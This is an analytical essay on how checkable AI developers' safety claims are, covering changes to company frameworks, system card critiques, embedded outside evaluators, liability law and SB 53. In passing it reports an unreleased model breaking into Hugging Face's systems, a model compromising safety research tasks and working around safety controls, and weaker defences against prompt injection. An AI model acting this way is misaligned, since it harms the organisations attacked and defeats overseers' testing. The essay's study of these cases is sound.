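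xAI's thresholds changed repeatedly. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) had used placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a virology test on which experts averaged 22.1%. Stelling and colleagues note that the final version in August dropped the draft's capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. The limits on dishonesty and restricted queries were still in the xAI (2025) framework of December. By April 2026, xAI (2026) was testing Grok 4.20 on "a modified version" of MASK, which made it harder to compare the result with the threshold or with earlier models.

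xAI removed both limits from its June 2026 framework. It now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment". This standard is vaguer than the old one, though the timing is clearer because xAI also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. Dropping the honesty limit removed little protection for the public because the limit was so lenient. The loss of the 1-in-20 limit is more serious because staff or an auditor could have tested it, even though outsiders couldn't.

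### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, a precaution it took without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

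OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had tried to clarify this in the model's system card.

The argument was about what triggers the duty. If High cyber capability is enough, the duty applied as soon as OpenAI decided to treat the model as High. If long-range autonomy is also required, someone has to decide how much autonomy counts. In the card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks", which may or may not mean long-range autonomy.

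OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it published the clarification with the model that the clarification exempted, so readers can't tell whether it chose the interpretation to suit the release. Someone who compared versions of the framework, as Zhu did, would also miss the change in meaning, because the text stayed the same. A fair grader would record both readings and mark the trigger as disputed. OpenAI's concession shows that outsiders couldn't tell from the text what the promise required, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise.

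A similar dispute followed in July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, as saying the model looked "awfully like" one that met OpenAI's criteria for Critical cyber capability. The founder of the Midas Project agreed that this was the plain reading. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development of a Critical model can continue, so the duty can arise while the model is still secret. Outsiders knew enough to ask whether the duty applied here only because the model had attacked another company.

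### How OpenAI and Google changed their wording

OpenAI's wording became harder to check in April 2025. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI assigned the ratings itself, but a reader could compare a published rating with the decision to release. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model with High capability once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A High rating no longer conflicts with a release, so a reader who suspects a breach has to show that the safeguards were insufficient. The group that advises on the safeguards consists of OpenAI's own leaders. Fortune also reported that the new version left open the possibility of releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

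OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision focuses more sharply on the most important risks and sets stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework lists kinds of safeguards for High models, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide. The critic also thought the High threshold for cyber risks was vague. The disputes of 2026 suggest the critic was right about the vagueness, at least for cyber risks.

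OpenAI is changing the framework again, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it prepared the new version and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements. A grader now has to check both frameworks for commitments.

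Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Stelling and colleagues found that Google was the only company to address all four areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research. Broader coverage gives a grader more promises to examine, but doesn't make any of them easier to check. Google's 11% for governance was among the lowest scores, which means its framework contains little about who makes decisions and who reviews them.

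### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it completely rewrote its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which Stelling and colleagues scored, is built on if-then commitments, which require Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

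| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or deployment of models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | A duty to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors; otherwise Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to |
| Timing | Full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for efficiency) or six months of improvements | A public risk report every three to six months, covering models up to a date at most 30 days before publication |
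| Automated AI research | "Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" at the higher of two thresholds | Twice the previous rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, or models that could replace all research staff at competitive cost |
| Outside review | Input from outside experts | A public review by at least one outside party, if a highly capable model is involved and the public report has significant redactions |

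Anthropic has become more precise about what it will publish but has weakened its commitments about when it will stop. Outsiders could notice if a scheduled risk report didn't appear. But one duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. Anthropic decides whether it has that evidence, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it did. The company concedes that these commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited".

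Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy partly because its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful developers continued. It said it could have defined the future safeguards so that compliance was easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

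thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The researchers behind GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company wouldn't follow in practice. They worried, however, that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Both views have merit. A promise that a company won't keep misleads the people who rely on it, but the old wording would at least have let them say that Anthropic had broken its word.

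Anthropic is more open than most developers about changes in wording. It logs each revision and usually gives a reason. After the February rewrite, readers pointed out that its threshold for automated research could refer either to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress from slowing, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

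Adding a number to a promise can weaken it, and the same log contains an example. Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted risk reports. Since July, it has required that at least 200 employees receive them, while the rest get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said that, as the company grew, some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

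## Having claims tested from outside the company

A claim can score full marks for specificity and still be false. The invented statement about forty testers and 200 biology questions earns 8 out of 8 even if the developer never ran the test, because the rubric covers only the wording. Developers also make honest mistakes. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 did best at "max effort" on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Two days later it corrected this to "high effort". It also corrected figures in three sections that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. Only someone who could compare the text with the results could have found these errors.

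### Who could test a claim

How much access that person needs depends on the claim.

| Who could test it | Example | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Any reader | Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | The company's website and a calendar |
| A researcher with access to the model | Grok 4's dishonesty rate on MASK is 0.43 | The public benchmark and the same version of the model |
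| An evaluator inside the company | Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | The logs, and the rules for flagging a completion |
| Nobody | The developer acts in line with society's interests | An agreed test, which doesn't exist |

A missing detail can prevent outside researchers from testing a claim. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", the names of two model families. Customers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) get dated versions, such as the one from August 7, 2025. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the card doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. Without that date, a researcher who gets a different score can't tell whether OpenAI's figure was wrong or the model was a different one.

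Access to the finished model isn't enough to test every claim either. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. The paper adds that many depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model, which an outsider can't see by sending it prompts.

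A claim can be untestable because the developer worded it vaguely or because nobody knows how to measure the thing it describes. Better wording helps only with vagueness. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A developer could state precisely that its model would never try to do this, and an evaluator with full access still couldn't determine whether the claim was true.

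### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

A careful reader can find a good deal without using the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assesses only documents, comparing the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

Simula's analysis found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some of the headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets, or settings that it doesn't offer through its public API. A well-funded outsider could pay for the computing but couldn't buy access to those settings. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders couldn't rerun any of the tests, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export control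 directive.

Simula also criticised Anthropic for a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. A researcher who reruns a test and gets a lower score than the one in the card may not be able to tell whether the card is wrong or the safeguard was active.

Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported unfavourable results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic included all of these results in the card, but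 Simula called their lack of prominence the clearest sign that the company had presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

Whether a headline is too reassuring is a matter of judgement, but any reader can check this criticism because the headline and the results are in the same document. Readers need the underlying rates as well as the ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold but would call for very different headlines.

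OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar limitations. Simula found comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called the problem industry-wide. Anthropic gave more information than the other two on how its models compare with competitors' and on contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier cards included.

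### Scores that changed with the test set-up

A precise figure can also change when someone runs the test differently, even if no one misreported anything. Stein-Perlman describes three cases in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of Meta's cyber tests | 5%, by Meta | 100%, by other researchers | Elicitation |
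| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21, by Anthropic | 0.51, by METR | Probably elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability | About 0.15, by DeepMind | About 0.72, by DeepMind | One attempt or several |

In Meta's case, the 5% mostly reflected how Meta had run the test. Meta concluded from its tests that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. According to Stein-Perlman, this conclusion was correct, but the tests hadn't ruled those abilities out. A reader who checked only the conclusion would have missed the problem.

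The RE-Bench scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported 0.24 for its newer model, Sonnet 3.7, so the scores for its two models differed by 0.03. METR's and Anthropic's scores for the same model differed by 0.30, so the choice of set-up mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this is because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but other differences in the set-up could explain part of the gap, and the measurements don't show which differences were responsible.

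DeepMind recalculated its score to give the model credit for several attempts. The effect of repeated attempts is easiest to see with tasks that a model either passes or fails. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer could truthfully report either 10% or 65% for this model. Anthropic previously planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, reasoning that a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate easily.

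Which figure is more useful depends on the threat. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked needs only one success, but someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment may not be able to tell one good answer from nine bad ones. A claim about what a model can't do should therefore include the number of attempts.

In all three cases, the lower figure made the model look less capable than it could be, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a claim that a model is safe. But Stein-Perlman calls these examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked", so they don't show how often developers' figures are too low.

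### Attestation for details a developer withholds

Outsiders can't repeat a test when its details are withheld because they would help someone build a weapon. The STREAM standard accepts an attestation in place of publishing those details.

METR has done much of this work. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark everywhere that nonpublic evidence had influenced its conclusions. When it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) added a summary of what Anthropic had redacted. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions.

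Attestations differ in strength. An evaluator may confirm only that it has read the missing passages, or it may say that they support the developer's conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, discloses that METR had read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A reader can't tell from that alone whether METR found them convincing.

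An attestation can be most useful when the evaluator disagrees with the public wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubling in the pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

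Anthropic's public sentence was specific and falsifiable, and it may well have been true. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which only readers of the private version could know. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

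Attestation worked less well for the evidence behind that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, so possible misuse by attackers was not the only reason. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

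Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the assessment, reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks is around twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Including models from all developers in one of the measurements lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. To understand why METR settled on 2, readers have to rely partly on its judgement of evidence that Anthropic withheld.

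### What Audit Cards ask evaluators to disclose

When an outside evaluator attests to a claim, readers rely partly on the evaluator instead of the developer, so they need to know about the evaluator too. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist of what anyone who evaluates a model should disclose. They based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts.

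Under access and resources, evaluators should report whether they could examine the inside of the model or only its answers, whether the safeguards were on, and how much computing power, time and money they had. Under integrity, they should report who chose them, who paid them and any possible conflicts of interest. They should also disclose their expertise and background, and state what would make the evaluation obsolete, such as further training of the model.

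Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, giving each report 0, 1 or 2 points per item. The average was 1.25 for explaining what was evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. No report got full marks for either of the last two. Developers wrote the only three reports with any information on integrity, and that information mostly concerned the people hired to provide a human comparison, not the evaluators. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero for integrity.

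Like STREAM scores, these measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A zero means that a reader couldn't find out whether an evaluator had a conflict of interest, not that the evaluator had one. The rules at the time did little to encourage disclosure. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight required or recommended disclosures about integrity and only two about access.

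Evaluators now disclose more about their ties to AI companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

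### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company.

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive internal access. The company said it wanted evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does, and that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*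 that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire examines their internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its project, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions.

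| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Selected models from different stages of training, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
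| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
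| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |

The OpenAI projects fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR reached a similar conclusion about the pilot in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

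The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. An unreleased model carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and Transluce couldn't tell the public if it found signs of similar behaviour in another internal model. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would know.

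The limits on how Apollo can use its conversations with employees give OpenAI some control over the evidence. For example, Apollo can publish an engineer's claim that staff turned off a monitor for a week only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms the claim. OpenAI also calls this confirmation an attestation, although here the evaluator relies on the developer to vouch for a fact. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

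The timing of publication is also negotiable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that a published claim was wrong.

Some critics think that evaluators who depend on a company's permission can't be a check on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its social ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR has since published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's warning threshold, which was inconvenient for Anthropic. This suggests that METR isn't simply repeating what Anthropic tells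 it. But METR still lacks independent authority, because no law obliges Anthropic to keep giving it access after a finding the company dislikes.

### Publishing evidence or verifying claims

Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that verification should come first, because the companies' claims about losing control of AI are imprecise and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies do to manage it.

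Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists. They would choose a question that matters, find several ways to gather evidence on it, and publish as much of that evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of difficult judgements. Companies could also copy one another's safety methods, which are hard for competitors to share privately in detail. And outside scientists could tell whether the evaluators were any good, since nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether an investigation was thorough or went easy on the company.

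Cotra concedes that evaluators have limited time and that companies will redact some information. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment published six weeks after Cotra's essay is a harder case because it omits most of the best evidence.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. This gives the evaluators a definite task. It also commits the developer to a statement that can turn out to be wrong, whereas an open-ended investigation may end with findings that don't contradict anything the company has said.

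Evaluators can already check many of the claims that companies make, without waiting for better science. METR needed only Anthropic's private figures to find that "not yet by a factor of 2" was a poor summary. In the cyber and RE-Bench cases, too, somebody ran existing tests in a different way. Cotra's argument applies best to broad conclusions, such as the claim that a model poses a low risk of escaping control. An evaluator could confirm every number behind such a conclusion and still might have no way to confirm the conclusion itself.

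Apollo's work at OpenAI will test four claims, some readier for verification than others. One is that models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers' safeguards) during internal use. A single logged attempt would refute this, but finding none would prove little if the monitoring was poor. Another is that "strong evaluations and red teaming" do not elicit subversion. Apollo would refute this by eliciting some, but a failure to do so will mean little until Apollo and OpenAI have specified what counts as strong.

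## How liability for false statements affects wording

If an outside evaluator shows that a developer's published claim is false, the developer may lose only some credibility, but a regulator or investor who proves it in court can make the developer pay. Because American law treats some statements as too vague to be false, the developer's lawyers may have a reason to remove the details that make a claim checkable.

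### Puffery and statements of fact

**Puffery** is praise that courts consider too general for anyone to rely on, such as "the best coffee in town". A company can be liable for a false statement of fact, but usually not for puffery. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes a definition from a suit over Ford's statements about vehicle quality: "generalized statements of optimism that are not capable of objective verification". That is close to the definition of an unfalsifiable claim, so the wording that scores worst for checkability is often the hardest to sue over.

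Companies can also protect themselves by wording a claim as a belief. Investors sued the oil company Anadarko over its statements about complying with health and safety standards. According to Shearman & Sterling, the court found that Anadarko was not liable for saying it *believed* it was in compliance, because those statements were opinions. In 2022, a judge let investors in the coal company Peabody pursue their allegations about a mine fire. He dismissed their other allegations because the statements they challenged were puffery, opinion or protected statements about the future, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022).

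### Massey and BP

Two disasters in April 2010 led to more detailed rulings on safety statements. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners, and investors sued, arguing that Massey had misled them about safety for years. In 2012 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused to dismiss the case, *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*. The ruling didn't establish what Massey had done, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

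| Massey's wording | What the investors cited against it | Why the court let the claim proceed |
|---|---|---|
| An injury rate of 1.67 for 2009 | Massey's own later correction to 2.33 | The figure was false, and a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important |
| "Industry leader in safety" | 7.03 serious enforcement actions per 1,000 inspection hours in 2009, against a national average of 2.95 for large underground mines | A court could determine whether it was true, and Massey had linked safety to its business success |
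| Violations occur "from time to time" | 124 citations at Upper Big Branch in the first three months of 2010 | The phrase was inconsistent with the number of citations |

The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked that keep a worker from normal work for at least a day. Massey's corrected rates for 2007, 2008 and 2009 were 28%, 31% and 40% higher than the ones it had published. The corrected rates still fell every year, so if Massey had claimed only that its injury rate was falling, the correction would not have disproved the claim.

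Publishing the rate also obliged Massey to give a balanced view of its safety record. The court accepted that a company doesn't have to disclose every important fact, but Massey had promoted one favourable measure. Massey answered that the mine regulator's website already listed every violation. The judge would not decide at that stage whether investors could have worked out the company's overall record from those listings.

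The other two phrases show that vague wording doesn't guarantee protection. Massey's claim to industry leadership, which the company called "immaterial puffery", implies a comparison with other companies, and data existed to make it. "From time to time" contains no number, yet it rules out constant violations. The court in effect asked what each phrase excluded. No trial determined whether the statements were fraudulent. According to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents investors, a court approved a $265 million settlement in June 2014.

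The other disaster was the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers. In *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dismissed investors' claims over BP's general statements about its "commitment to safety" and "safety culture." According to The Race to the Bottom, a corporate law blog, the investors had not explained in enough detail why those statements were false. The court allowed claims over statements about how much oil BP could recover, the rig's safety record and the size of the spill. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the judge would not let investors sue over "puffery," which included general remarks about corporate culture.

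The surviving claims included numbers that later events could contradict. Before the accident, BP had stated that it and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of oil a day, nearly twice its worst-case estimate for a spill. The well released over four million barrels in 87 days, or roughly 46,000 a day, and BP couldn't contain it even though this was less than a tenth of the claimed capacity. After the explosion, a BP executive said the company's best estimate of the leak was 1,000 barrels a day. The investors cited an internal document, dated the day before that statement, with a "best guess" of 5,758. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists the case as settled, with a final judgment in February 2017.

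Two federal judges, ruling about a month apart, reached different results on similar phrases about commitment to safety. This may be partly because Massey tied its safety record so closely to its profits, with slogans such as "a safe mine is a profitable mine". A cautious lawyer who read both rulings would conclude that a company takes some legal risk when it praises its own safety in general terms, and more when it publishes a number.

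### How judges treated boilerplate warnings

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examines court rulings on the warnings that American companies give investors about what might go wrong. It covers a larger number of rulings, which matters because a few famous cases can't show how judges usually treat vague language. A 1995 law protects companies' forecasts if they come with "meaningful" warnings, and Congress wrote in its report on the law that boilerplate doesn't count.

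The study covers 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled explicitly on whether the warnings were adequate. A program measured specificity by counting names, places, dates and amounts in each company's warnings, and the result was compared with that of the company's most similar competitor. Vaguer warnings did better, though they should have done worse if judges followed the official guidance. Moving from the first quartile of vagueness to the third reduced the probability that a judge would find the warnings inadequate by 13.7%, and moving from the first quartile of length to the third reduced it by 7.6%.

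One explanation is that a specific warning covers fewer risks. When judges found warnings inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out an important risk. Judges may also use length as a shortcut for assessing quality. One judge who dismissed a suit against Motorola noted that its warnings were specific and ran to more than eight pages.

The researchers also studied letters in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, told companies that their warnings were deficient. Companies that used wording common in their industry were about 0.5% less likely to get such a letter, for a move between the same quartiles. In a sample of 200 letters, the SEC's most common complaint was a lack of specificity. Yet companies with less specific warnings were no more likely to get a letter, and in some tests they were less likely.

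The researchers caution that vagueness may not have caused the better results, because the vaguer warnings could have been better in ways they didn't measure. The finding about judges came mostly from names of people, organisations and places, not from numbers, so it is weak evidence that publishing a failure rate would get a developer into legal trouble.

A broad warning protects a company because it covers many possible failures, while a broad reassurance, such as "Nobody can jailbreak this model", exposes it to liability for the same reason. The study's findings apply best to the general disclaimers that Chae and colleagues found in model cards, such as "may generate harmful content", and less well to result claims.

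### What California's SB 53 requires

Most of these rules penalise false statements without requiring companies to publish anything about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to Fortune, does both for AI developers: it requires them to publish safety information and penalises false statements. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

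A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments and risks from using models internally. After a material change to the framework, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This should make it harder to replace a file without telling anyone, as some developers in Zhu's study did.

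When it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework

A system card that contains this information is enough.

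SB 53 also bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also barred from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

The California legislature wrote in the law's preamble that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law requires a developer to report only one of the rubric's four elements, the outcome. The developer doesn't have to report the number of attempts, the elicitation or the score that would have changed its conclusion. A summary such as "our assessments found that catastrophic risk was low" might well satisfy the law.

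The penalties are also modest. Legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and Massey's settlement was 265 times the maximum fine.

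According to the California Legislature's analysis, a developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement or breaking its own framework. The penalty for breaking a framework gives developers a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI could defend its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly because its framework was ambiguous. A company that had promised a named safeguard by a certain date would not have had that defence.

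The law lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could harm public safety, cybersecurity or national security if published. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

### The EU's model report

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more detail. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers was due to begin in August 2026.

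A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a model report before putting one of its most advanced models on the market. The developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement is close to a falsification condition, and SB 53 has no equivalent. The developer must also include samples of the model's inputs and outputs from its evaluations, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself.

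The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. A developer can therefore be specific with the AI Office while keeping its public wording vague. Someone who grades only published documents would miss any improvement in the full report.

### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

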